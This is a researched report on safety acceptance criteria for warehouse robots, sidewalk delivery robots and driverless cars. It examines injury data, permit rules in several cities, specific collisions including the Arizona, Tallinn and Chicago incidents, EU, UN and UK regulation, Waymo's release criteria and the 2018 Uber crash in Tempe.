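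Robots lose time when they slow down, and how much they lose depends on how busy the warehouse is. Zhang and colleagues simulated 15 robots and 9 workers. The robots halved their top speed of 1 m/s whenever a person or an obstacle came within a set distance. With that distance set at 5 metres, there was no backlog when an order arrived every 50 seconds. When one arrived every 15 seconds, delays grew steadily, and workers were also close to robots more often. The slowing distance with the best safety score was 3 metres at the slower order rate and 4.5 metres at the faster one, while the distance with the best productivity was 1 metre at both.

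The safety score measured only how near robots came to people, so we can't use the simulation to estimate how many would be hurt. It is still a good reason to run the site test at the pre-Christmas order rate, with people walking about. A slowing distance that engineers chose when orders were low may be wrong in December, and someone may have shortened it by then to clear the backlog.

### How often robots hit people

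INRS, France's institute for occupational safety, has noted a number of serious accidents with automated guided vehicles but gives no count or rate. American data give a minimum count. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers file with the federal safety regulator when a worker goes into hospital, has an amputation or loses an eye. Most involved stationary robots. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly broken bones in the legs and feet.

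The federal reports list 27 serious injuries in eight years, which is not many for a country with so many warehouses, but they leave out workplaces in the many states that run their own safety agencies. Near misses and minor injuries such as bruised shins don't reach the regulator. The reports also don't record how many robots were running or for how long, so nobody can calculate an injury rate to compare with that of forklifts driven by people.

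The injuries to legs and feet match the standard's focus, which includes the leg-sized cylinder and a clause on foot protection. Other accidents match it less well. Blaise (2026), an engineer at INRS, points to people hurt when the machine tips over, its load falls, or it hits an obstacle that then lands on them. For example, a truck could nudge a stack of pallets onto a picker in the next aisle who was never in its path.

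Warehouses arguably protect bystanders better than streets do. The company decides who comes in and can tell them how the driverless trucks behave. It can also move a rack that blocks the view, paint a walkway or close an aisle. The detection system must meet a required level of reliability, and testers check it with a physical object of known size and colour. Nearly everyone near the trucks is a healthy adult who knows the risks, which would be a reckless assumption on a sidewalk.

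The safety of lorry drivers who come in for a signature, and of temporary staff who start in the busiest week of the year, depends on training and on doors that stay shut. Pilz holds the employer responsible for both and says that workers must be fully aware of how the vehicles operate. An acceptance test can check that the training exists at sign-off, but not whether people who arrive later will receive it.

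### Injuries from the pace of work

A robot can also injure a worker without coming near her, by bringing shelves so quickly that she has to lift, twist and reach all day at a rate her body can't sustain. She usually isn't a bystander, since the robot is serving her. But these injuries may well outnumber collisions, and a company that counts only collisions will miss them.

The best-known figures come from *How Amazon Hid Its Safety Crisis* (2020), in which Will Evans of the American newsroom Reveal used Amazon's internal records from 150 warehouses for 2016 to 2019. Serious injuries per worker were more than 50% more common in warehouses with robots than in those without. Evans also reported that pickers who used to handle about 100 items an hour were expected to handle up to 400 once robots brought the shelves to them. The injury comparison did not adjust for differences in the buildings,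 goods or workforce, which could explain part of the gap.

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, separates severe injuries from minor ones. Severe injuries were about 40% lower in Amazon's robotic warehouses, but non-severe injuries were 77% higher. This makes sense if robots take over the heavy hauling and leave people with faster, more repetitive work. The result seems to contradict Reveal's, but Reveal counted injuries as "serious" even if they only moved a worker to lighter duties, so the difference may be partly due to how each defined a serious injury.

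Whether warehouse robots meet a safety criterion can depend on which injuries it counts. If a conventional warehouse had 30 severe and 70 minor injuries a year, the changes that Burtch and colleagues found would give a robotic one 18 severe and about 124 minor injuries. The robotic warehouse would do better under a limit on severe injuries but worse under a limit on all injuries, because the total would rise from 100 to about 142. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many minor injuries one would accept to prevent a severe one, and the buyer should decide that before seeing the results.

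The usual acceptance criteria either don't address the pace of work or push it up. The VDI guideline makes throughput a target the supplier has to meet, and at 600 deliveries an hour, somebody has to pick from 600 shelves an hour. However, under its ergonomics provisions, the EU's Machinery Directive requires manufacturers to reduce operators' fatigue and stress, including by avoiding a work rate set by the machine.

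ISO 3691-4 is supposed to help manufacturers meet that requirement. The Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *Industrial trucks* (2024), has a table matching each legal requirement to clauses of the standard. For ergonomics, it lists the clauses on general requirements, the truck's operating modes and the preparation of the zones. Those clauses can keep a truck from trapping a picker against a wall, but none of their headings mentions the pace of work. A manufacturer could follow them all and still supply a system that makes pickers work at a punishing pace.

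Laws that directly limit the pace of work tend to regulate the employer after the robots have arrived. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and has banned quotas that prevent them from taking breaks or following safety rules. A buyer could limit the pace earlier by writing a maximum number of items per picker per hour into the contract. The performance test would be a convenient time to check this limit, because the trucks and pickers are working at full speed and the engineers are already timing deliveries.

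## How sidewalk delivery robots are approved, and whom they have hurt

The conditions set before a robot arrives matter more on a sidewalk than in a warehouse, because a warehouse can train the people who work near its robots and keep almost everyone else out, while a city can't do either on a sidewalk. In the United States, these conditions come from state laws, city permits and agreements with universities.

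### State laws, city permits and campus agreements

State laws tend to call a delivery robot a "personal delivery device" and treat it much like a pedestrian. Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington* explains that in Virginia a robot on the public right-of-way has the same rights and responsibilities as a pedestrian. Its operator needs at least $100,000 of liability insurance. State law, rather than the county, authorized the robots in Arlington, where the county expected the robot company Avride to start a pilot in April 2026.

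A bill before the Illinois General Assembly, for example, would require a robot to have a system that can bring it to a controlled stop, a top speed of 10 mph (16 km/h) on sidewalks, and the "capability" of following the rules for pedestrians, though a robot with that capability could still break them. According to the Assembly's summary, a single $100,000 insurance policy could cover all of an operator's robots. The bill would also stop local authorities from making their own rules on certain aspects of the robots, so a city might be unable to tighten a criterion it thought too weak.

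On a campus, the company makes its agreement with the university. Campus visitors are not parties to that agreement and will probably never read it. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* reported that Starship Technologies was operating at 30 American universities. Campus trials can also lead to city ones. Smart Cities Dive reports that Chicago's pilot is technically an expansion of one that Starship ran at the University of Illinois Chicago.

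### What three cities require

Chicago had to change its city code before it could run a pilot of delivery robots. City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022) describes an amendment that would define the devices, allow them on sidewalks and crosswalks, and require a permit to operate them. The city's business and transportation departments would set the detailed terms. The transportation commissioner wanted to find out whether robots could safely replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users", but the announcement doesn't specify how many injuries or blocked sidewalks would count as failure.

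The announcement also called the two-year permits non-renewable, but in 2025 a council committee considered an ordinance to renew Coco Robotics' permit, according to McDevitt's *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit*. A second company, Serve Robotics, joined the pilot program that September. The permits require both companies to report injuries, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. The city also reviews monthly reports from each company, according to the public radio station WBEZ.

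The transportation departments of Los Angeles and Washington, D.C., have published more of their conditions, Los Angeles in *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021) and Washington in a summary titled *Personal Delivery Devices*.

| | Los Angeles (2021 rules) | Washington, DC (summary of terms) | Chicago (announcement and press reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum weight | 100 lb (45 kg) | 90 lb (41 kg) without cargo | Not stated |
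| Maximum speed | 5 mph (8 km/h) on sidewalks and crosswalks; 15 mph (24 km/h) on roads | 10 mph (16 km/h) | Not stated; both companies give 5 mph |
| Yielding to pedestrians | No explicit rule, but robots must not impede pedestrian travel | Always | Not stated |
| Insurance | $1 million liability, plus a $1 million umbrella policy | Not stated | Not stated |
| Reports to the city | Deliveries, routes, collisions with "traffic or property", theft, vandalism, hacking | Property damage, and injuries to people or animals | Injuries; monthly reports |
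| Test with pedestrians before approval | None | None stated | None stated |

The last row matters most for bystanders. In Los Angeles, the operator meets with city staff before approval and shows them a demonstration vehicle, but the rules don't require the vehicle to stop for anybody. Washington's rule that robots must always yield is a proper criterion for protecting pedestrians, but it lacks a validation target, since the summary doesn't specify how a company should show that its robot yields, to whom, or how reliably.

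The speed and weight limits are easy to check, but they allow quite different machines. The heaviest robot that Los Angeles permits carries about 113 joules of kinetic energy at its top sidewalk speed. Washington's carries about 410 joules before anyone loads it, over three and a half times as much. Either figure may be defensible, but neither text relates it to the injuries that a collision would cause. (The 50 kg robot from the invented city would be too heavy for both.)

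The Los Angeles rules require operators to give bystanders a way to report a safety problem, put a Braille sign on each robot, and plan how to consult older and disabled people. In places, though, the rules pay more attention to customers. The application must include a screenshot of how customers will see the robot's location and arrival time, and the city can ask operators to survey their customers. The listed grounds for ending a permit include failing to put robots into service within 30 days but don't specify a number of injuries, although the city can end any permit at any time.

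### The success figures that companies publish

The companies mostly publish totals. Enterprise Estonia's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership* reports that Starship has completed more than 9 million deliveries and has 2,700 robots in over 270 locations. Coco cites more than a million miles of deliveries.

These large totals are decent evidence that the robots can do the job. They don't include how many deliveries the robots attempted, so we can't calculate a completion rate from them. They also leave out injuries, so a delivery counts as completed even if the robot knocked somebody over on the way.

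Chicago's figures come closer to a safety record. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, a reprinted Chicago Tribune article, says that in 2025 Coco and Serve reported "just a handful of safety incidents" over nearly 30,000 sidewalk miles. But the incidents in the city's records include a Coco robot recovered from a canal and three Serve robots that ended up flipped over. The harm in these cases was probably to the robot, so a count that combines them with injuries to pedestrians is a poor measure of either.

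### Arizona State University, 2023

On 22 September 2023, Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, waited for a Starship robot to pass and then walked behind it. The robot suddenly reversed and knocked her down. Two cameras recorded the accident.

Van Buhler (2023) writes in the campus police report, *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident*, that there was nothing visible in front of the robot to make it back up. Shortly before, it had reversed when a car tried to enter the garage, but this time there was no car. After hitting Perez, it drove forward a few feet and reversed towards her again as she lay on the ground. Perez told the officer that it tried to back into her a second time. The police analyst who reviewed the video found that it stopped before reaching her. The video review does not support the allegation, described by Wilkins (2026) in *Delivery Robot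 Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, that the robot rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up.

The officer saw a fresh cut about 10 cm long on her arm and noted that she was in a lot of pain and had trouble walking. The police recorded no crime. According to their report, Starship's representative asked for her details so that he could offer insurance information and "promo codes". KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that she sued in July 2026, alleging that doctors later diagnosed a spinal fracture and that Starship failed to operate the robot safely. Her lawyers say the impairment is lifelong.

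A suitable criterion would require the robot to check the space behind it before reversing, and to stop before reaching anyone who walks into that space. Testers could check this by pushing a padded dummy on a trolley across the space just behind the robot after it has passed. Washington's duty to yield would forbid what the robot did, but neither its summary nor the Los Angeles rules mention reversing.

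Remote monitoring, Arizona's main safeguard, would not have helped Perez much. State law requires a human to monitor the robots remotely and each robot to be insured for at least $100,000, according to a lawyer interviewed by KYMA. If Perez was half a metre behind the robot and it reversed at 1 metre per second, the person monitoring it would have had half a second to notice and stop it, less any delay in the video link. Noticing in time would have been even harder if that person was watching several of the 19 robots Starship had out that morning.

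### Jersey City, 2025

News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’* (May 2026) reports that Conor Shannon broke his shoulder and injured his head in a collision with an Avride robot. A witness, Sarah Ahern, said the robot pulled into the street directly into his path. The crash happened in October 2025 in an on-street bike lane, according to NJDOT BPRC, the New Jersey transportation department's resource centre for walking and cycling.

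Shannon hired a lawyer to sue Avride and Uber, whose food delivery service used the robot. The lawyer argues the companies are testing their machines on residents who never agreed to it, and thinks this may be the first reported case of a delivery robot seriously injuring someone. Perez's accident came two years earlier, so if she did fracture her spine, Shannon's case was not the first. Avride declined to discuss the crash because of the legal action, but said its robots strictly follow traffic laws and safety regulations. If the witness's account is correct, it is hard to reconcile with Avride's claim.

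Limits on weight and speed wouldn't have prevented this crash. The robots in Jersey City weigh up to 55 lb (25 kg) and travel at up to 5 mph (8 km/h), so each has at most about 62 joules of kinetic energy. A cyclist and bicycle weighing 85 kg together have about 1,300 joules at 20 km/h. Most of the energy in such a crash comes from the cyclist, so a robot stopped in the middle of the lane could have been just as dangerous.

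The criterion should require the robot to wait at the kerb until it can clear the lane before any cyclist could reach the crossing point. If clearing the lane takes 3 seconds, a cyclist at 20 km/h would cover about 17 metres as the robot crosses, so the robot has to see further than that, possibly past a parked van. A test with pedestrians at walking pace would not show whether it can detect a cyclist in time.

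Washington comes close to this criterion by requiring robots to follow the traffic rules for pedestrians, which generally forbid stepping out in front of moving traffic. It also has a stricter rule that robots must always yield, but only to pedestrians. New Jersey has no uniform policies regulating the robots or their use of sidewalks, according to NJDOT BPRC.

### Tallinn, 2026

At about 6 pm on 26 October 2026, a Starship robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus and the robot collided, and standing passengers fell. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) gives the city transport company's figure of up to nine injured. Some later articles changed this to "at least nine".

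The robot never touched any of the injured passengers. Its sensors could have recorded contact with a bus, but not a man falling inside it. An acceptance test that counted only collisions between robots and people would have recorded no incident on this trip.

The two companies give different accounts of what happened next. Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, reported that the robot left before the police arrived, and a transport company official said it had fled, "if you can put it that way". Starship replied that its telemetry showed the robot moving to a safe spot beside the road and staying there for several minutes, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a register of robot incidents. Both accounts could be true if the police arrived after those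 several minutes. The transport company said the police still had to establish what happened.

Starship did not dispute that the robot misread the signal. It blamed the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement, and how the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. It rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated. Its head of operations said there were many lessons to learn, "but exceptional situations do occur". An illuminated advertisement near a traffic light doesn't seem very exceptional in a city, though the combination of all three conditions may have been.

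The obvious criterion is that a robot must not cross on red. Washington and Virginia already require this by holding robots to pedestrians' traffic rules, and Estonian robots presumably have to stop at red lights too. But the American rules don't require a test of whether the robot can read the lights. A better criterion would include that test and require the robot to wait when it is unsure. Testers would then take the robot to the most confusing junctions on its routes after dark. In late October it is already dark in Tallinn at six, so a trial in June could easily have missed the problem. An ISO 13482 certificate would not replace this test, because the standard has no requirements for robots in road traffic.

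Robots need a separate acceptance criterion for their behavior after a collision. The robot in Arizona drove off while Perez was still being helped, and the one in Jersey City tried to keep going until Ahern blocked it with her leg. A sensible rule would require the robot to stop, alert a human, and stay nearby until that person releases it, moving only as far as necessary to get out of traffic. The Los Angeles rules have no such requirement. Washington's summary calls for "swift removal" after a malfunction, which makes sense for a broken robot on a crosswalk but could encourage an operator to remove a robot from the scene of an accident.

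### Bus shelters in Chicago, 2026

On 22 March 2026 a Serve robot drove through the glass side of a Chicago bus shelter. Two days later a Coco robot smashed another. Nobody was hurt, but people wait in bus shelters, often with children, and someone could easily have been behind the glass.

The two companies gave different explanations in *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), an article republished by GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three sensors had failed at the same time, although one normally catches what another misses. That reasoning works only if the sensors fail for different reasons. If each sensor independently misses an obstacle once in 100 times, all three miss it once in a million. If all three miss clean glass in dull light, the second and third add almost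 no protection at a bus shelter. Vijay Kumar, the university's dean of engineering, suspected that the light and the reflections were to blame.

Coco said that the glass was hard to detect in the muted light, and that a remote operator chose to steer around one of the shelter's posts by going through the shelter. It said the sensors had not malfunctioned. By this account, human supervision, which Arizona reportedly relies on as a safeguard, was part of the cause. Coco called the crash rare and isolated, and said it was the company's first collision with a structure like this in over a million miles. Both companies changed their procedures afterwards.

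A simple criterion would require the robot to stop for a clean pane of glass in dull, wet and bright conditions, both when it drives itself and when a person steers it. The city's 2022 announcement contains no such requirement. After the crashes, Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing what works and what needs improvement. That is a fair description of a pilot, but the companies could have found this problem by testing the robots with a pane of glass in a yard before they reached a bus stop.

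### Blocked sidewalks

Josh Robertson, a Chicago resident, started a petition to pause the pilot after a robot with bright headlights came towards his family and they instinctively stepped aside. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) reports that other Chicagoans also think the robots are a safety hazard. More than 800 residents had signed the petition when CBS News interviewed Robertson. He said the most common complaint was obstruction, such as a robot stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk, and that those affected included people using wheelchairs, walkers and crutches. These complaints went to Robertson, who is campaigning for the pause, and nobody seems to have checked them independently, but robots that stop in the middle of a sidewalk have very likely blocked a wheelchair at some point.

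NJDOT BPRC cites a September 2025 news report about a man with cerebral palsy who voiced concerns after a collision with a delivery robot in West Hollywood, California.

A robot that blocks someone's way can put them at risk, even though the obstruction itself doesn't injure them. Someone on foot can usually squeeze past or step off the kerb, but a wheelchair user may have to turn back to the last ramp and continue in traffic.

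Los Angeles regulates blocked sidewalks better than it regulates collisions. Its rules forbid robots from waiting on kerb ramps, crosswalks and sidewalk corners or at bus stops, and they require operators to leave the clearance that disabled people need. But the time limits are too long for a wheelchair user stuck behind a robot, who needs it to move within seconds. A robot counts as "dwelling" rather than parked for up to an hour, and an operator has two hours to deal with a badly parked or broken robot after the city reports it. A useful criterion would set a minimum clear width, perhaps 90 cm, and limit how long a robot may leave less than that.

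Stationary robots can injure people too. Anthony Jonas told CBS News that he turned a corner, stumbled over a robot, hit his eyelid on its visibility flag and needed stitches. The Tribune article describes a 33-year-old man who tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and also needed stitches. Serve replied that the person "simply walked away" with no visible marks, although it later processed a claim for him. A limit on how hard a robot may hit someone wouldn't cover people who walk into one, but criteria requiring soft, flexible flags and restricting where robots may wait around blind corners might.

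### Why nobody can compare injury rates

The two reports of stitches are probably about the same man, but the published accounts don't make it certain. The larger problem is that most places have no common count of the people delivery robots injure.

The cities also differ in what they require operators to report. Los Angeles requires them to describe collisions with "traffic or property". Read literally, this would cover the bus in Tallinn but might not cover Perez, a parking attendant on foot, unless an official regarded her as traffic. Washington requires operators to report injuries, which would clearly cover Perez. It should also cover the bus passengers, but only if the operator learned that they had fallen. NJDOT BPRC lists inconsistent incident reporting among the gaps in how cities govern these robots.

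In Chicago, the companies reported a "handful" of incidents, and the petition's organiser received complaints about the same two fleets. The companies may not notice when someone swerves or trips, and they have a reason to prefer a low number. The petition attracts people who already dislike the robots, and several of them may have reported the same stalled machine. The companies' reports are probably the better guide to injuries, and the petition is probably the better guide to how often robots get in people's way, but neither gives a reliable count.

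Calculating a rate also requires a measure of exposure, such as miles travelled or hours spent near pedestrians. Starship counts deliveries, while Coco counts miles. A mile along an empty suburban street is far less risky than a mile past a school.

Public information isn't enough to calculate a reliable injury rate for Starship's robots. The injuries described here, one in Arizona and up to nine in Tallinn, come to about one for every 900,000 of the company's 9 million deliveries. But the delivery total isn't a record of injuries, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar reports haven't been made public. The Arizona case became widely known only because 404 Media obtained the police report through a public records request.

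## How driverless cars are approved for the road

American operators of driverless cars must tell the federal road safety regulator about every crash in which someone alleges an injury, so the public record is much better than for sidewalk robots. The approval process is also more demanding, but it relies heavily on a document the developer writes about its own car.

### Safety cases and unreasonable risk

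A developer sets out its claims about a car's safety, and the evidence for them, in a document called a safety case. For example, it might claim that the car can stop from 50 km/h for a pedestrian in dark clothing at night. It would then explain that the sensors detect the pedestrian at 80 metres and the car needs 30 metres to stop, and attach the track tests that support both figures. A reviewer can challenge any part of this, for instance by asking whether the sensors also detect a wheelchair user at 80 metres.

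UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, is a standard for safety cases. It lists the topics a case has to address, with a chapter on interaction with people and other road users, and calls for an independent assessment. It sets no pass marks for how safely the car must drive. A developer could conform to it with a strict limit on pedestrian injuries or a fairly lax one, if the assessor accepts the argument for that limit.

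The top-level claim of a safety case is usually the "absence of unreasonable risk". ISO 21448 leaves the meaning of "unreasonable" to society's moral concepts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) instead defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users, that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This definition is close to a positive risk balance, the rule that a machine is acceptable if it causes less total harm than the humans it replaces.

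Because the definition uses the word "overall", the hypothetical driverless cars that cut total injuries but doubled those to pedestrians could meet it. A separate provision of the regulation prohibits the car from putting the lives of people inside it ahead of the lives of those outside. That provision concerns how the car behaves in an emergency and doesn't set a limit on pedestrian injuries.

### Who gives permission

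In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. As of March 2026, the country had no federal regulation for automated driving, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. Permission to operate therefore depends mostly on the states.

California tightened its rules on 28 April 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company already testing without a driver must complete another 50,000 autonomous miles before it can deploy its cars. It must also submit a comprehensive description of its safety case, which the DMV may discuss with outside experts, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*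 (2026). Robotaxi companies must also meet the state Public Utilities Commission's requirements, which the new rules leave unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The 50,000 miles provide little evidence about pedestrian safety. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes a benchmark for human drivers on the streets it serves, which works out to one crash that injures a pedestrian every 2.9 million miles. A car ten times as dangerous to pedestrians as a human driver would still have about an 84% chance of completing the 50,000 miles without injuring a pedestrian. The department's review of the safety case is therefore much more important than the mileage.

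The EU approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Its 2022 regulation requires the manufacturer to define the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data and the performance of careful human drivers. A footnote gives one fatality per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, though manufacturers may use another method. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026. At an assumed average of 25 km/h, that is about 17.5 million hours, so a fleet that just met the EU figure would cause one or two deaths over that distance. The EU figure doesn't distinguish between passengers and pedestrians.

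The regulation is more specific about people crossing the road. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, and a cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. These are proper criteria for protecting bystanders, and the approval authority can test them. But 5 km/h is a normal walking pace, and a child chasing a ball runs faster. The regulation allows for the possibility that the car cannot avoid hitting a faster pedestrian.

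The EU's small-series approval scheme limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* prepares to lift that limit, starting with cars that park themselves. These cars may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions in their path. Testers place a "smallest relevant object" behind a curve, on a ramp and in the middle of a parking space. However, the regulation defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect, and lets the manufacturer specify it. If a manufacturer specifies a standing four-year-old, the test may not show whether the car stops for a toddler sitting on the ground. An approval authority should therefore question whether the object is small enough before it looks at the results.

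The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a stricter comparison than the EU's definition. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and at making roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. This standard excludes drunk drivers, who count towards the average human crash rate. Gardner (2026) reports in *UN automated driving regulation* that the Act still needed secondary legislation in July 2026, and expects Britain to draw heavily on new UN rules for the technical details.

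The UN's vehicle forum adopted global rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a driving system must at least match a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must show it poses no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring it after deployment. AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, published by CTV News, explains that the forum added identical rules to two treaties. Under one, the 1958 agreement, countries accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to it and voted under the other, a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition.

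The regulation under the 1958 agreement had not taken effect by early December 2026. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the parties have six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do, which means 13 of the 62. It will therefore very likely enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected this to take about a month.

The UN rules will set no pass mark for pedestrian injuries if the final text follows the January draft that Sidley analysed. Under that draft, the car's driving "shall not cause a collision" and the car should aim to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid, but there are no quantitative performance requirements. The manufacturer must propose the numbers in its safety case, and the authority must decide whether they are good enough.

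### Waymo's twelve release criteria

The fullest public example of how a company makes this decision comes from Waymo. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, May 2025) sets out twelve criteria that the company reviews before it releases a new version of its driving system.

| Criterion | What Waymo reviews |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse |
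| Cybersecurity | How an attacker could get in and what harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars |
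| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law, with minimum test scores and targets for priority behaviours |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations with a high potential for injury, including undiscovered ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by the worst plausible harm |
| Risk management | Risks that remain above "very low" after mitigation |
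| Field safety | New dangers that appear while the cars are in service |

Waymo tests collision avoidance in scenarios where someone else creates the danger, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and compares its system's results with those of a reference model. One reference model represents a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. This is a demanding standard, since real drivers get tired and look at their phones. Each scenario counts for or against the system, depending on whether the system avoids more collisions or injuries than the model. Waymo sets separate minimum scores for different groups of scenarios and keeps conflicts with vulnerable road users apart from conflicts with other vehicles, so good results with cars can't make up for bad results with pedestrians.

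Good results can offset bad ones within a group of scenarios. Suppose a group contains 100 scenarios with pedestrians, and the system does better than the reference driver in 20 and worse in 5. The group's score could well be positive, even if all 5 of the worse results involve small children. The review of high-severity situations might catch this, but a buyer or regulator who adopted the criterion should ask to see both the score and the scenarios that went badly.

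Predicted collision risk is an estimate of how often collisions will happen in normal service. Waymo combines collisions that its cars have had with simulated ones, such as a near miss that could have been a collision. It then compares the predicted rate per million miles, at each level of severity, with a human benchmark adjusted for where the cars will drive. Separating the rates by severity prevents a large fall in minor collisions from hiding a small rise in serious injuries. Reviewers also consider how confident they are in the difference, whether the new release is worse than earlier ones, and how the car behaves in particular types of interaction. The prediction is only as good as the simulation, which can omit the same hazards that the designers overlooked.

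The criterion for impeded progress covers cars that stop, slow down or get stuck when they shouldn't. Waymo sets target rates for such events near high-speed roads, for delays to other vehicles, and for cars that staff have to recover. It also estimates how much these events add to the predicted collision rate. The criterion is sensible because a car that stops dead in a fast lane endangers the people behind it. It also gives developers a reason to keep the car moving. The published description mentions delays to other vehicles but not to pedestrians, so it's unclear whether a car standing across a crosswalk for two minutes would count if it held up only a wheelchair user.

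Waymo uses qualitative analysis to judge the criterion for vulnerable road users, which is the one most directly about bystanders. Reviewers gather notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people from all the other criteria, and study clusters of similar events. They also compare measured results, such as collision rates and collision avoidance scores, with targets that depend on the context. Judgement is useful here because a new release will have injured few pedestrians or none before its approval, so an expert may learn more from a near miss than from an injury rate of zero. But an outsider can't check the judgement, and two honest reviewers could disagree about the same events.

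Favarò and colleagues publish no targets for any of the twelve criteria. They argue that industry and regulators will need to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after discussing more precisely which measurements to use. Waymo does set its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to change them to fit the results. Technical staff propose the targets, a steering committee of senior leaders reviews them, and a Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. All of these people work for Waymo, as do those who check the process independently of the technical teams.

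None of the criteria is a formal safety gate that a release must pass regardless of its results on the others. The Safety Board could therefore, in principle, approve a release that missed its target for vulnerable road users. A single event can still block a release, and Favarò and colleagues say that this has happened. The Board can also limit the damage from a wrong decision by capping the fleet's mileage, introducing the release gradually or keeping it out of certain cities.

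In Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, chief safety officer Mauricio Peña says the company wants to help officials and the public understand what "safe enough" looks like. The criteria show what Waymo evaluates, but without the targets, outsiders can't tell which results it would find unacceptable.

### Uber's crash in Tempe, 2018

At about 10 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

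The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then about 110 metres away, travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h), and could have stopped in roughly 30 metres by braking hard. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and after each change it predicted her path without using her earlier positions. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, yet the software kept predicting she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. The NTSB found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

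The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard and the employee time to take over, but she had been looking at her phone. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert, began to slow gently and hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had braked at its permitted maximum of 7 m/s² from the start of the delay, it would have hit her at less than 20 mph, assuming that the brakes reached full force at once.

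Some evidence suggests that Uber's engineers were under pressure to make rides smooth. Julie Bort of Business Insider reported in November 2018, from internal documents and interviews, that Uber was preparing a demonstration ride for its new chief executive and that a product team wanted no more than one "bad experience" per ride. Soon afterwards, according to Bort, engineers turned off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. The timing suggests that comfort was the motive but doesn't prove it. The NTSB attributed the decision to false alarms, which are also a safety problem, since a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag can injure its passengers and the people behind it.

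The most obvious missing requirement was for the car to recognise and brake for a person crossing away from a crosswalk, in the dark, at the speed limit of every road on its route. Testers could have checked this on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. Uber also needed a limit on missed or late braking to balance its concern about false alarms. If engineers measure only unnecessary braking, they can improve the result by making the car brake less. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and simulated the same encounter with revised software, which began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

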